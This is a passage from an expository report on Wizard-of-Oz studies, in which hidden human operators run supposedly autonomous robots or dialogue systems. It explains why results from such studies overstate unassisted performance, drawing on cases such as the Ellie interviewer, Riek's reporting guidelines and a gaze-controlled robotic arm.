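# When evidence gathered with a hidden human operator overstates an autonomous system

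## What a hidden-operator study is and what it can show

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, people interact with a machine they believe is autonomous while a hidden person performs some or all of its functions. Researchers have used this method since the early 1970s, mostly to test speech interfaces, robots and virtual characters before their software is written. The research literature usually calls the hidden person a "wizard", but this report uses "operator". Such a study measures the operated system, meaning the machine together with its operator. But readers often want to know about the unassisted system, which is the same machine running with no person hearing, deciding, correcting or stepping in.

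One example of a hidden-operator study uses Ellie, an animated woman on a screen, built at the University of Southern California to talk with people about depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. An experimenter tells the participant that the system recognises speech and uses "a complex series of equations" to choose its replies. During the interview, no other person is in the room. Ellie asks where the participant comes from, later how easily they sleep, and near the end what they are most proud of. Between questions, Ellie nods, murmurs "uh huh" and offers sympathy.

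Two people in another room control Ellie. One picks her words and the other picks her nods, smiles and looks of concern, because a single operator could not manage both. They choose from a fixed menu, which *SimSensei Kiosk* (DeVault, Artstein and colleagues, 2014) lists as 191 utterances and 23 nonverbal behaviours. The utterances include 87 interview questions, 25 expressions of empathy, 5 of surprise and 26 prompts such as "could you tell me more about that?" Suppose the participant says that the nights have been bad lately, and stops. The first operator hears the words, the tone and the silence, judges whether the person has finished, and clicks on a prompt, a word of sympathy or the next question. Software then animates the choice. According to *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues), the operators decided when to speak, whether to follow up, whether to express empathy,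 and when to nod or smile.

The operators contributed more than it appears from the menu, which became clearer when the team wrote software to replace them. Knowing when to exclaim "wow!" seemed to need a deep understanding of the story, so the automatic Ellie never does it. The operators had also sensed when a prompt would draw out more. The software uses the length of the answer instead, and in one example it gives a prompt after any answer shorter than four seconds.

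### Where the method came from

Schlögl, Doherty and Luz (2015), in *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications*, trace human simulation back to a 1971 test of a self-service airline ticket kiosk. The best-known early case is from 1983, when Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz studied whether people could write letters by dictating to a typewriter that recognised speech. Nobody could yet build such a machine, so for *Composing letters with a simulated listening typewriter* they used a hidden typist. *Perspectives on Ozlab in the cloud* (Pettersson and Wik, 2014) describes how the typist keyed in what the participant dictated, the system replaced every word outside a set dictionary with a row of Xs, and the text appeared on the participant's screen. This was an important precaution because the typist could understand any word, and limiting the vocabulary brought the simulation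 closer to the imperfect recogniser that engineers might one day build. The study forecast that people "will probably be able to compose letters" with such machines, as quoted by Murray, Arnott and colleagues in *Experiments with a Full-Speed Speech-Driven Word Processor*.

John Kelley recalls in *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)* (2018) that he coined the name around 1980, as a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University, for a study in which a curtain hid him from the participant. People typed requests to a calendar program in ordinary English. In the early sessions Kelley did all the understanding himself, and he used what people typed to extend the program's dictionary and grammar. These sessions were a step towards a "hands-off" program that would need no operator. After 16 trials the vocabulary had almost stopped growing and the program recognised more than 90% of what people typed. Later researchers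 have often used a hidden operator without this repeated refinement. Riek reviewed 54 human-robot experiments published from 2001 to 2011, and only 24.1% reported using the method iteratively.

### How much the person does

The amount of human work varies widely across studies. At one end is full remote control, where operators control everything the system says and does. In *Laying Down the Yellow Brick Road*, Bonial, Marge and colleagues (2017) asked participants to direct a robot through a distant, house-like building by talking to it. One operator listened and replied in a chat window as if the robot were writing. When an instruction was clear and feasible, that operator passed a simplified version to a second operator, who drove the robot with a joystick.

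In other studies, a person performs only one function. During a three-month gallery installation, Dow, Mehta and colleagues (2010) had operators type what players said; algorithms then interpreted the player's intention, chose from pre-written dialogue and animated the characters. Even one human function can matter a good deal. The algorithms worked from a human transcript, so the installation did not show how they would have coped with a speech recogniser's mistakes.

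Under supervised autonomy, the machine proposes or takes actions, and a person can approve, change or stop them. Schlögl and colleagues describe a progression in which the operator begins as a controller who simulates the technology, becomes a moderator who approves its output, and ends as a supervisor who overrides it only when necessary. The number of overrides is a poor measure of their effect, because two in an hour may come at the two moments that would have decided how the session went.

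Monitoring after the fact is the lightest form of human involvement. The machine replies by itself, and a person reads the conversations later and perhaps telephones a user who seemed to be in trouble. The call doesn't change any reply, but it is still an intervention because it deals with the consequences of the conversation for the user. A trial that asks users how they are doing some weeks later also measures the effect of those calls. Supervision and monitoring often involve no deception, and participants may know about them. This resolves the ethical concern about deception, but it is still hard to infer from the results how the system would perform alone.

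### When a simulation is a fair one

In *Simulating speech systems* (1991), Fraser and Gilbert reviewed the hidden-operator technique and proposed a general method for it. Researchers still judge simulations by Fraser and Gilbert's conditions. *Design by simulation*, a section of the 1997 EAGLES handbook, explains these conditions for designers of spoken dialogue systems.

*A person must be able to imitate the future system.* Sometimes people are too slow. Nobody can search a large database by hand in a realistic time, and a typist at an ordinary keyboard struggles to keep up with speech. *Listening typewriter simulation studies*, a partial replication of Gould's experiment, addressed the typing problem by using machine shorthand. An operator who is too good causes more trouble for anyone reading the results. To imitate a recogniser that gets 95% of the words in its vocabulary, the operator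 would have to pretend to mishear one known word in twenty, more or less at random, after hearing them all correctly. *Design by simulation* calls this "an almost impossible task" and suggests having the operator type the words and letting a program add the errors. Gould's Xs worked on the same principle.

*Someone must be able to specify the system's behaviour beforehand*, and in more detail than a programmer would need, because the operator has to know which inputs to treat as not understood. This requirement is circular when, as often happens, researchers run the simulation to find out what the specification should be. The handbook's solution is to work in phases. In the first phase, the operator acts with nearly full human ability. The data from that phase yield a rough specification, which constrains the operator in the next, and the simulation and specification gradually converge. A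 result from an early phase therefore describes a much more capable "machine" than one from a late phase.

Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves (2020), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz*, show how loosely a simulated system can be specified in practice. Their 21 participants gave spoken orders to a robot vacuum cleaner while an operator, who appeared to be an observer in the same room, chose its spoken replies on a laptop and started and stopped it from a tablet. The outline script did not count "move" as a valid command, but when a participant used the word, the operator accepted it on the spot, and it stayed valid for everyone afterwards. This was quite sensible for a study of how people phrase commands, but it means that the first and last participants were not using the same system, and that nobody could have said in advance what the robot would "understand".

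*The simulation must convince the participant.* A synthetic voice helps, and the operator should use only knowledge that a computer would plausibly have. Experimenters put much of their effort into keeping the simulation convincing. Seven of the 20 practitioners Schlögl and colleagues interviewed mentioned the difficulty of hiding the operator. Porcheron and colleagues write of "papering over the cracks". Their robot could not find its position again after stopping in the middle of the floor, so when a participant told it to stop, the operator instead sent it back to its base, a command that also began with a pause.

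However, success at convincing people is weak evidence about the machine. Pettersson and Wik borrow a distinction between implemented automaticity (how much the machine does by itself) and perceived automaticity (how much it seems to do by itself). The two vary independently. Participants can report only on perceived automaticity, and a skilful operator can make a machine seem fully automatic when it does nothing by itself.

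### What the study estimates

The central inference can be put in one line. For whatever outcome a study measures (a rapport score, the share of tasks completed, a change in symptoms),

**average outcome with machine and operator = average outcome with the machine alone + the operator's contribution**

The study estimates the left-hand side, but people usually want to make a claim about the first term on the right. The operator's contribution is by definition the difference between the two, and a study made up only of operated sessions does not measure it. This leaves one equation with two unknowns. A larger sample narrows the uncertainty about the total but gives no information about how the total divides between the two unknowns.

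The operator's contribution can also be negative. Nine of the 20 practitioners interviewed by Schlögl and colleagues named delays caused by the operator as a problem, more than named any other. An operated system may well be slower than the finished product would be. The contribution also depends on both the operator and the system, since the same operator might add far more to a bad dialogue system than to a good one.

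"The machine alone" can mean two things. One is the robot from the study without its operators. Bonial's robot would not move or speak in that condition, and nobody would make a claim about that. People who generalise from such a study usually mean a future robot with software in the operators' place. The size of the gap then depends on how good that software is, which nobody can observe before the software exists.

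Ellie is useful here because the team later built an automatic version to replace the hidden operators and asked its users the same questions. DeVault and colleagues compared 120 face-to-face interviews, 140 sessions with hidden operators and 91 automatic sessions.

| Average rating | Human interviewer | Ellie with operators | Automatic Ellie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapport | 74.42 | 80.71 | 75.43 |
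| System usability | – | 74.37 | 68.68 |
| "Ellie was a good listener" (1 to 5) | – | 4.10 | 3.56 |
| "I was willing to share information with Ellie" (1 to 5) | – | 4.03 | 4.07 |

If the project had ended with the operated sessions, the team could have truthfully reported that people felt more rapport with a virtual interviewer than with a human one. But the automatic Ellie's rapport score was statistically indistinguishable from the human interviewers'. People's willingness to share hardly differed between the operated and automatic versions. An operator can raise one measure a lot and another not at all, and I doubt anyone could have predicted which measure it would raise here.

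The five-point drop in rapport cannot be attributed to replacing the operators alone. The groups took part at different stages of a two-year project, and the automatic Ellie had about 100 utterances to choose from, compared with the operators' 191. Some of the drop may come from having fewer utterances.

### Questions the method can and cannot answer

Whether a hidden-operator study can answer a question depends largely on whether the question is about the user or the machine. What people say to a certain kind of machine depends mostly on the people. Fraser and Gilbert (1991), in *Effects of system voice quality on user utterances in speech dialogue systems*, compared 100 flight enquiries between two humans with 100 in which callers concluded, without being told, that they were talking to a computer. These callers spoke differently, and their speech was generally easier for a computer to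 analyse. Designers can use this finding before they build an enquiry system, and it did not require a working one. However, people's later remarks depend on how well their earlier ones were received, so Ellie's operated sessions record what people tell an interviewer with a human sense of timing.

The method is also good for testing whether a design is worth building. This is its most common good use, and 13 of the 20 practitioners gave exploring design ideas as a reason for using it. Negative results are stronger evidence than positive ones. If people dislike a product when a human supplies its understanding, they will probably dislike it with weaker software too, unless their objection was to the operator's delays. If they like it, the designers have a reason to go ahead and build it.

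The method also works for studying how people react to a fixed behaviour or to a belief about the machine. Gratch and colleagues told some participants that a computer controlled Ellie and others that a person did, and independently varied which was true. Participants who believed a computer was in control reported less fear of negative evaluation (16.54 against 18.61) and less effort to manage the impression they made (56.29 against 59.76). Who was actually in control had no detectable effect on either measure. This is a well-supported finding about users, and it is stronger because the study included both computer-controlled and human-controlled sessions.

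The same experiment also shows a limit of such evidence. The team excluded nine automatic sessions because the system failed. That was reasonable for a question about belief, but those sessions are among the most informative in the study about whether Ellie works. Operated sessions would never have produced these failures, because an operator works around faults.

Safety is even harder to judge from sessions with a hidden operator. An operator who sees a participant in distress will step in, and should, so the participant never receives the harmful reply. A dangerous system with an attentive operator can therefore produce the same incident-free record as a safe one.

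## Establishing what the person did

Before drawing conclusions from a study's results, a reader has to find out what the operator did. The usual labels are little help, since "Wizard of Oz" can mean one typist transcribing speech or two people running a whole conversation, and "semi-autonomous" can mean almost anything in between. A more reliable method is to list the machine's functions and record who performed each one, with what information, under what rules and how often.

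| Function | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Hearing and seeing | Who turned speech, gaze or gesture into something the machine could use? |
| Interpreting | Who worked out what the user meant? |
| Deciding | Who chose the next action or topic? |
| Wording | Did a person type replies freely, pick them from a menu or edit generated text? |
| Timing | Who decided when to speak or wait, and how long did replies take? |
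| Movement | Who steered the body, face or arm? |
| Repair | Who noticed misunderstandings and put them right? |
| Safety | Who watched for danger, and what could they stop? |
| Breakdowns | Who restarted, covered for or discarded a failed session? |

One control can cover several rows. Steinfeld, Jenkins and Scassellati (2009) observed in *The Oz of Wizard* that an experimenter who drives a robot through a cluttered room supplies its mobility, path planning and perception all at once. A paper that mentions only "remote-controlled movement" may therefore leave out the person's largest contribution.

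The operator's information includes what they knew beforehand, such as the order of the tasks or the participant's answers to a questionnaire. The operator can follow a strict script, choose from a menu or use their own discretion. How often they intervened has to be measured against the total number of replies, because ten corrected replies are a lot in a session of forty but very few in four thousand.

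Functions shared between the person and the robot are harder to mark. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (2025), a review of 70 studies of robots that help people through social interaction, marked a function as human if the robot depended on a person for even part of it. If a person could take over but the robot could also manage alone, the review marked the function as the robot's. The first rule suits the inventory. The second is fine for cataloguing what robots can do but too generous for judging results, because the person may have taken over in the sessions that mattered. The inventory should therefore include optional operators, with a count of how often they stepped in.

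Evidence of what the person did is often scattered. A screenshot of the operator's controls may show what they could see, and the list of excluded sessions may reveal breakdowns. A safety protocol may mention people who supervised the conversations, as staff did in the trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot. If a report leaves a function unexplained, the reader should enter "unknown" and assume a person did it when judging any claim about the unassisted system. This assumption will sometimes understate what the system can do, but overstating it is more dangerous when people are going to use the system without an operator.

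### What papers reported about their operators

*Wizard of Oz studies in HRI* (Riek, 2012) reviewed 54 human-robot experiments. Operators most often handled verbal processing, in 72.2% of the experiments, and they handled non-verbal processing in 48.1%. The papers on these experiments reported much less about how the operators worked.

| Practice reported | Share of the 54 experiments |
|---|---|
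| Constrained what the operator could produce | 90.7% |
| Worked iteratively | 24.1% |
| Constrained what the operator could perceive | 11% |
| Trained the operator before the experiment | 5.4% |
| Measured the operator's errors | 3.7% |

The last figure amounts to two experiments. (The training figure doesn't match any whole number out of 54; three would be 5.6%.) All of these figures are shares of papers that *reported* a practice. Some teams surely trained their operators without reporting it, but a reader can't tell which.

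Of the 54 experiments, 49 (90.7%) limited what the operator could make the robot do, while 6 (11%) reported limiting what the operator could perceive. Even if all 6 were among the 49, at least 43 experiments limited the operator's control of the robot without reporting any limit on the operator's perception. This gap matters most to anyone who wants to know what the machine could do alone.

Limiting a system's output does little to remove human judgement. A system might have only two replies, "please go on" and "you may want to talk to a doctor about this", with a psychologist listening to the participant's voice and picking one. Every choice still rests on a clinical judgement about tone, hesitation and content. Software with the same two replies would have to make that judgement from whatever its microphone and speech recogniser picked up. If the study found that the system sent the right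 people to a doctor, that result would mostly reflect the psychologist's skill at listening.

Researchers have practical reasons to constrain output first. A fixed list of phrases is easy to prepare, keeps the robot's speech consistent and lets the operator answer quickly. Constraining input takes more work because the team has to control what reaches the operator from the participant, for example by showing the operator only an error-prone transcript. In the studies covered by *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, operators who handled hearing essentially provided "perfect speech recognition". No product of that period had it, and some teams in the review avoided speech input because the available recognisers were too inaccurate. Operator restriction removes the operator's extra inputs one at a time, which can measure how much they contributed.

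### Riek's questions

Riek responded to these findings with reporting guidelines, a list of 23 questions in four groups.

How many robots did the researchers use, and of what kind? Which components were autonomous, and which did the operator control? What could the robot do, and what did the researchers hypothesise about the robot? The question about components is closest to the inventory above, and describing the robot as "semi-autonomous" doesn't identify which components the operator controlled.

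How many users took part, in total and in each trial? Who were they, and how did the researchers find them? What instructions did they receive, and what did the researchers expect them to do? Did they believe the simulation, and what did they expect of the robot before and after the experiment? Instructions can make the machine's task easier. If the experimenter asks people to speak in short commands, neither the hidden operator nor the machine has to understand the hardest input.

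How many operators were there, and were they researchers, lab mates or people with no knowledge of the project? Did they know the hypothesis? How much training did they receive, and what kind? What could they recognise and produce, and how did the researchers control each? How did the researchers control for the operators' deliberate and accidental errors? Deliberate errors are part of the simulation, since a realistic machine should sometimes fail, but accidental errors are faults in it, so readers can learn very little from a combined count.

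An operator who knows the hypothesis can favour it without meaning to, perhaps by replying slightly faster or choosing a more helpful response from the menu. Operators usually do know it, because the person who designs the experiment generally acts as the operator, as Schlögl and colleagues note. They recognise the risk of bias, but warn that even people who know more about the subject would need considerable familiarisation and training to replace the designer. A practical compromise is to keep the designer as operator and hide from them which condition each participant is in, where the set-up allows it.

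These questions concern the study as a whole. Where did it take place? What stayed constant in the environment, and how did the researchers ensure this? What scenarios did they use? Was the experiment part of an iterative design process? Does the paper discuss the limitations of the method?

The list has no question about how often the operator acted or who was responsible for the user's safety. These omissions are unsurprising in guidelines for laboratory robots, but each would be serious in a report on a companion or therapy system.

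### Which side of the interaction is real

Riek's review also drew on a classification by Steinfeld and colleagues, who treat the behaviour of a human-robot system as a function of the robots, the people and their environment. Researchers can simulate the robot's side or the human side, or measure one closely and largely ignore the other. The names are confusing, because "Wizard" stands for the robot's side and "Oz" for the human side.

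| Combination | Robot's side | Human side | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Oz | Simulated | Real, measured | A robot tells people to throw expensive textbooks in the trash |
| Wizard with Oz | Partly simulated or in a simplified setting | Real, measured closely | People judge how near a robot should come, in a bare area of 3 by 3 metres |
| Oz of Wizard | Real, measured | Simulated | Vision software tracks human poses under simple assumptions about bodies and movements |
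| Oz with Wizard | Real, measured | Present, hardly measured | A robot clears mugs at events such as a laboratory open house |
| Wizard and Oz | Real, measured | Real, measured | Eleven teams compete with search-and-rescue robots |
| Wizard nor Oz | Simulated | Simulated | A computer model predicts how a collision-warning system will perform |

The classification helps readers see whether a result is about the person or the machine. The mug-clearing robot failed in roughly 20 of 220 attempts to put a mug in the dishwasher. That is useful evidence about the robot, gathered among real people, but it doesn't show whether those people liked having it around. The textbook experiment gave good evidence that people are more willing to follow an odd request from a robot in the room than from one on a screen, but none about whether a robot could manage such an exchange by itself. A therapy chatbot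 that researchers test on scripted patients would count as Oz of Wizard, because the software is real and the patients are simulated.

Steinfeld and colleagues preferred studies in which a real person uses a real robot in the environment it is meant for. But their main purpose was to defend studies with simulated people, which reviewers tended to distrust. They argued that assuming people follow a simplified model is no riskier than assuming researchers can accurately predict future technology. This is a fair point, and readers make the second assumption when they treat a human-operated robot as a preview of an autonomous one.

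The six combinations are too coarse to replace the inventory, because they treat the robot's side as one thing. In the gallery installation, people typed out players' speech and algorithms did the rest, so none of the six describes it well.

### What operators improvise

Even complete answers to Riek's questions would mostly describe what a team planned. Porcheron and colleagues could compare their plan with what happened because they filmed their sessions with the voice-controlled vacuum cleaner and recorded the operator's screen.

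Much of the robot's apparent speed came from the operator anticipating commands. The manufacturer's app took up to about 30 seconds to register which zone the robot should clean. The operator had learned from earlier sessions that people usually pick the nearest zone first, so in one session the operator selected that zone while the other researcher was still explaining the task. When the participant gave the command, the robot answered and set off within seconds. If software had waited for the command, the robot would have taken up to about 30 seconds to set off.

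The operator also made a choice that the team later described as a possible error. A participant interrupted the robot to say, "I'm going to direct you to a new area to clean." The operator had moved the pointer to another reply, but switched and sent "Sorry, I don't understand your request." Under the team's script, the correct reply to a request to clean without a location was "Where should I clean?" But the participant's sentence was ambiguous, and the operator had about a second to decide. Whether the choice was an error depends on how one reads the script, which may be one reason so few papers report an error rate.

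Later in the same session, the robot stopped for half a minute and then turned back to its base. The other researcher remarked aloud that it was having a problem. The operator typed "I have a problem", and the robot spoke the words in its synthetic voice. The message was partly a signal from one researcher to the other, but to the participant, the robot seemed able to notice and announce its own faults. Nobody had designed that ability, so a list of the robot's functions would not have included it.

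To keep the sessions consistent, the operator wrote each new rule on a sticky note and copied it into a document afterwards. This is good practice and takes little effort. Even careful teams find consistency difficult. Schlögl, Doherty and Luz analysed three studies in *Managing Consistency in Wizard of Oz Studies* and found that operators' behaviour can vary significantly, which may affect participants' experience. A reader should therefore look for a log as well as a protocol. The log should include the time of each action, every departure from the script, and the session in which each new rule began.

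### Whether reporting has improved

Interest in the problem has grown. Riek, Gunes and colleagues say that two of them, as programme chairs, created a theme on reproducibility for the main human-robot interaction conference in 2020. Some authors now work through Riek's guidelines explicitly. In *Too good to be true*, Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024) had a small humanoid robot offer people at a university a cookie, sometimes with two dollars for eating it. They explain that the only operator was the main researcher, who knew the hypotheses, had practised in a pilot study and followed a script. He watched through the robot's cameras and sat close enough to overhear the conversations.

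The paper is otherwise better than most, and it gives enough detail for a reader to find its weak points. The operator started the robot's greeting, so he may have influenced which passers-by it addressed. When he made a mistake, the team either did not record that participant's data or added a comment to it. Their list of 27 excluded participants includes people with dietary restrictions, people who guessed that it was a study and one who ran away, but it has no entry for operator errors, so the number of mistakes is unclear.

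*Achieving Interaction Fluidity in a Wizard-of-Oz Robotic System* (Baptista De Lima, Hough and colleagues, 2026) updated Riek's review with 14 recent papers. Only three discussed delays, and only two clearly let the operator interrupt or correct an action under way. The reviewers often could not tell whether the operator saw through the robot's camera or had another view, perhaps of the whole scene. This is the same weakness Riek found in 2012, since a paper that doesn't establish what the operator could see has not constrained what they could perceive. The sample is small, and the reviewers chose criteria for smooth interaction rather than repeating Riek's counts, so their results cannot show a trend in either direction.

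*Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* reports that 68.6% of its 70 studies used fully autonomous robots, but this is weak evidence that the problem is fading. Its search terms favoured work on machine learning and artificial intelligence, and the reviewers excluded papers if two readings left it unclear whether a person or the robot handled a function. The figure therefore covers only papers that were clear about their operators. Even among these, a person handled hearing in 12 of the 32 studies that used it and vision in 17 of the 51 that used it.

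Standard reporting forms could help, but the best-known proposal has little on what the operator did. *Towards Improved Replicability of Human Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bagchi, Holthaus and colleagues, 2023) presents a draft form from a working group of the engineering standards body IEEE, which authors would attach to their papers as an appendix. The form has detailed entries for recruitment, demographics, hypotheses, statistics and data. Its only field covering the operator is "Control Method", where authors state whether the system was autonomous, operated or a hybrid and list the control variables. A team could complete that field honestly with one word and leave nearly all of Riek's seven questions about the operator unanswered. A separate field for excluded trials is more useful, because authors must give the number of exclusions under each criterion, including system failures.

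### A worked example

Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues (2025) filled in a table based on Riek's guidelines for *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms*, so their study is a good test of how much readers can learn from such a table. They were designing a robotic arm for people with severe motor disabilities. In their laboratory study, 24 people without such disabilities wore eye-tracking glasses and looked at an object, such as a cup or a fork. The arm then performed a task with the object, but it was the experimenter who started the matching program, after watching the participant's gaze on live video at a computer two metres behind them.

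| Function | Who performed it, and how | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | The glasses tracked the gaze; the experimenter read it from the video | How often the experimenter acted on a gaze that missed the object |
| Interpreting | The experimenter, who knew the order of each participant's tasks | How much came from the gaze and how much from knowing the order |
| Deciding | The participant chose an object; the experimenter started the task | What rule the experimenter used for stray glances |
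| Wording | Not needed, as the arm did not speak | – |
| Timing | The experimenter reacted within a second; the arm moved after one to five seconds | How the delays varied between participants and tasks |
| Movement | Software followed programmed paths to objects in fixed places | How the arm would manage in an ordinary kitchen |
| Repair | No procedure given | Whether the experimenter ever corrected a choice |
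| Safety | The team kept the participant's space apart from the robot's; there was an emergency stop | Who was responsible for pressing it |
| Breakdowns | One wrong mode setting stopped the robot; the team discarded the session and tested someone else | Whether smaller errors occurred |

This is a fairly complete picture by the standards of the field. The paper also states that the experimenter knew the hypothesis. But some entries in the original table are less informative than they look. For what the operator could produce and recognise, the table refers to a passage in the text, which reports that the team discussed these variables before the test but does not list them.

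The most important and easily missed detail is that the experimenter knew the task order. One participant praised the system for recognising the fork even though they had glanced briefly at the bottle. A gaze-tracking program might well have reached for the bottle, but the experimenter could probably ignore a glance that did not fit the next task. Fischer-Janzen and colleagues rightly take the favourable comments on object recognition as a sign that the simulation was convincing, but these comments are not evidence that the recognition would work without the experimenter.

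The same paper gives a rare estimate of how software would have handled the same input. The team calculated that an automatic trigger, set to respond once the gaze had rested on an object for half a second, would have succeeded in 70% of selections. Gaze on the cup met that threshold in 92% of cases, but gaze on a small food item near the participant met it in only 38%. So the participants rated a robot that responded to many selections the trigger would have missed.

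The 70% could be too low or too high. The analysis covered only about the last second before the arm moved, and a real system could wait longer. A shorter threshold would also catch more selections, but more of them would be accidental. But the team had told participants to look only at the object they wanted, and had drawn the target areas to fit the objects' outlines. Software that had to find the objects itself might draw larger, overlapping boxes and confuse one object with another.

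### Page limits and exploratory aims

Limited space in a conference paper is a much weaker reason to omit these details now that they can go in an appendix. Bagchi and colleagues argue that a standard form would even free space in the main text for methods and results. They also cite a team that tried to combine results across human-robot studies and found 121 relevant papers but could use only 26. Too little reported data is a key obstacle to such work.

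The appeal to exploratory aims is stronger. A team that wants to learn how people phrase commands needs an operator who can improvise, and Porcheron and colleagues argue that improvisation helps designers explore what a system might become. They also consider a complete plan unfeasible because participants can say almost anything. Demanding a measured error rate from such a study would be unreasonable. But an exploratory aim justifies only a looser procedure and more modest claims, not omitting the procedure from the paper. The more an operator improvises, the less readers can infer from the script and the more they need the log. Even a four-page paper has room for two sentences on what the operator could see and hear, and how often they departed from the script.

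## How an operator changes the results

An operator usually hears more accurately than a speech recogniser and has a better sense of when to speak. Operators also repair mistakes before participants notice them and adjust to each person. Participants respond by talking differently, which further changes the results.

### Hearing and timing

Suppose a participant says flatly, "I'm, um, sleeping all right, I suppose." An operator with a headset hears the words, the hesitation and the tone. A speech recogniser typically passes only a string of words, some of them wrong, to the rest of the software. If the recogniser drops "I suppose", no later component can recover the doubt. This is why the researchers behind CheckItOut, a telephone system for ordering library books, showed operators the recogniser's faulty output.

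Interpreting what someone means is a different kind of help from transcribing their words, although operators often do both. Dow and colleagues had operators type what players said, and in their gallery installation they also tried having the operator choose the meaning. The sessions in which the operator chose the meaning gave no evidence about the software's ability to interpret speech.

Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira (2026), in *Users and Wizards in Conversations*, measured how much difference it makes when an operator can hear the participant directly. Five novice operators, all with some experience of performing, controlled a Furhat, a robot head with a face projected onto a mask. Each of 25 users had three five-minute conversations with it about ethical dilemmas, such as whether robots should be judges. The operator used different equipment each time:

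- **Transcript and menu:** the operator watched a fixed video, read the speech recogniser's transcript and clicked on prepared lines, which the robot spoke in a synthetic voice.
- **Live sound and menu:** the operator had the same controls but could also hear the user.
- **Virtual reality:** the operator wore a headset that showed the view from the robot's head. The robot reproduced the operator's own voice, gaze and facial expressions.

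| | Transcript and menu | Live sound and menu | Virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating of the robot (1 to 5) | 2.78 | 3.29 | 3.83 |
| Pause before the robot replied | 6.70 s | 2.69 s | 2.27 s |
| Chance that the robot interrupted when the speaker changed | 17.8% | 13.9% | 5.8% |
| Time the user spent talking | 93 s | 106 s | 123 s |

The first two columns are the most useful, because only live sound differs between them. Adding live sound cut the average pause by four seconds and raised the robot's rating by half a point. The small fall in interruptions could be chance. Three operators said the transcript version was frustrating, because the transcripts contained errors and made it hard to time a reply. Two felt rude when they interrupted people.

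The virtual-reality results are harder to interpret because the voice, the choice of words, the facial expressions and the operator's view all changed at once. Virtual reality also made the deception harder to maintain. When asked afterwards whether a person might have controlled any of the systems, 42% of users picked the virtual-reality one, and just over half of those mentioned its voice.

All three versions used the same robot and the same operators. A team that had only the transcript version would have rated the robot mediocre, while a team that had only the headset version would have rated it rather good. Results obtained with a human operator therefore depend on the operator's equipment as well as the operator's skill, and readers need to know about both. The exact figures are less certain, since only five operators took part, each with just an hour of practice.

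### Silent repair and adaptation

Operators also catch errors before they reach the participant. *Field Trial Analysis of Socially Aware Robot Assistant* (Pecune, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes SARA, an animated assistant that recommended sessions and contacts to people at a large conference. The guests included politicians and chief executives, and the team wanted to avoid serious mistakes, so the software proposed each step of the task and an operator approved it with a click. When a guest asked an unexpected question, the operator could block the software's choice and pick a fallback line from a list, and the guest would have seen only an assistant that coped with the question.

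The analysis can also leave out this kind of repair. The team studied 69 of these conversations, about five minutes each, to learn how the quality of the recommendations affected rapport. They recorded response times, interruptions, word counts and what happened to each recommendation, but their list of measures doesn't include how often the operator overruled the software, so readers can't tell how often SARA would have gone wrong. The response times also include the time the operator took to read the proposal and click.

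Adaptation is harder to see than repair because it happens when nothing has gone wrong. Ellie's operators chose from the same menu for everyone, but they could give a quiet participant more prompts than a talkative one. One of Miniota's operators found the headset version more challenging with withdrawn or defensive users, because it was largely up to the operator to build rapport. The operator worked hardest with these users, and they are probably the ones a simple program would have served worst. An operated system may therefore seem to serve different users more equally than its software would alone, because people who mumble, hesitate or answer in an unusual way get extra help from the operator.

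### How small differences add up

A small advantage in each reply can become a large one over a whole conversation. In an invented example with 20-turn conversations, a system handles 98% of turns properly with an operator and 85% without one. If a failure in one turn doesn't affect the others, the chance of a flawless conversation is the success rate raised to the 20th power, which is about 67% with the operator and 4% without.

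| Invented example | With an operator | Unassisted |
|---|---|---|
| Success per turn | 98% | 85% |
| Conversations with no failure | 0.98²⁰ = 67% | 0.85²⁰ = 4% |
| Average number of failures | 0.4 | 3 |

A gap of 13 percentage points per turn has become 63 points per conversation. How much this matters depends on the outcome being measured. Three clumsy replies in a chat about films might barely lower a user's rating, but a single bad reply to someone in danger could do serious harm. An operator can therefore have a very large effect on safety while changing average satisfaction only modestly.

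Real failures tend to cluster because the same accent or noisy room keeps causing trouble. Suppose the unassisted system succeeds in 98% of turns with three-quarters of its users but only 46% with the rest. Its average is still 85%, and half of all conversations are now flawless, but for a quarter of users most turns fail. An operator who understands the difficult accent would hide this group completely, and an average success rate would not show it either.

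### Users change their behaviour

The invented 85% is close to the accuracy of a real spoken physics tutor. *Differences in User Responses to a Wizard-of-Oz versus Automated System* (Thomason and Litman, 2013) compared 25 students who used the automatic tutor with 21 who used a version with a hidden operator. The operator only listened to each answer and marked it correct or incorrect. Software did the rest, and nobody told the students about the operator. In the automatic version, the speech recogniser had a word error rate of 19% (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken), and the software agreed with a human judge on 87% of answers.

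In 72% of its mistakes, the software marked a correct answer wrong. The students who used it gave about 81 answers each, so the average student would have had roughly eight correct answers rejected, which was good reason to lose confidence in the tutor.

Students also spoke differently with the automatic tutor. When asked how the directions of two forces compared, nine students said "they are opposite" with the operator, which was the most common answer there. With the automatic tutor, two said this and eight just said "opposite". Some also spoke slowly and loudly, pronouncing every syllable, and one took almost four seconds to say "yes". A recogniser trained on ordinary speech could easily make more errors with such exaggerated speech.

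Thomason and Litman found differences on questions that made up 67% of all the answers, but they tested 79 features of speech on each of 111 questions, and chance alone would produce many differences in that many tests. To screen out chance findings, they compared the results with random divisions of the students. After ten repetitions, the questions that still showed differences made up 58% of the answers, though some of these differences could also be due to chance.

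The direction of the differences is more convincing. On all ten questions where pronoun use differed, students used proportionally more pronouns with the operated tutor, as people do when they answer in full sentences. The team also trained simple programs to guess from an answer which version the student had used, and they beat the obvious guess on 21 of 97 questions, compared with about five expected by chance. But the two groups came from separate experiments, so the operator may not explain every difference between them.

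A much larger comparison shows that the change in users' speech depends on the task. *Analysis and Detection of Differences in Spoken User Behaviors* (Elmers, Inoue and colleagues, 2024) examined Japanese conversations with ERICA, a human-like android. In one task, ERICA listened attentively while people talked about subjects such as food or travel (109 sessions with an operator, 100 automatic). In the other, it gave people a practice job interview (29 with an operator, 44 automatic). The researchers divided each person's speech at every pause of at least a fifth of a second.

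| Users' speech | Listening, automatic | Listening, operator | Job interview, automatic | Job interview, operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of a stretch, in characters | 9.91 | 10.63 | 14.00 | 11.46 |
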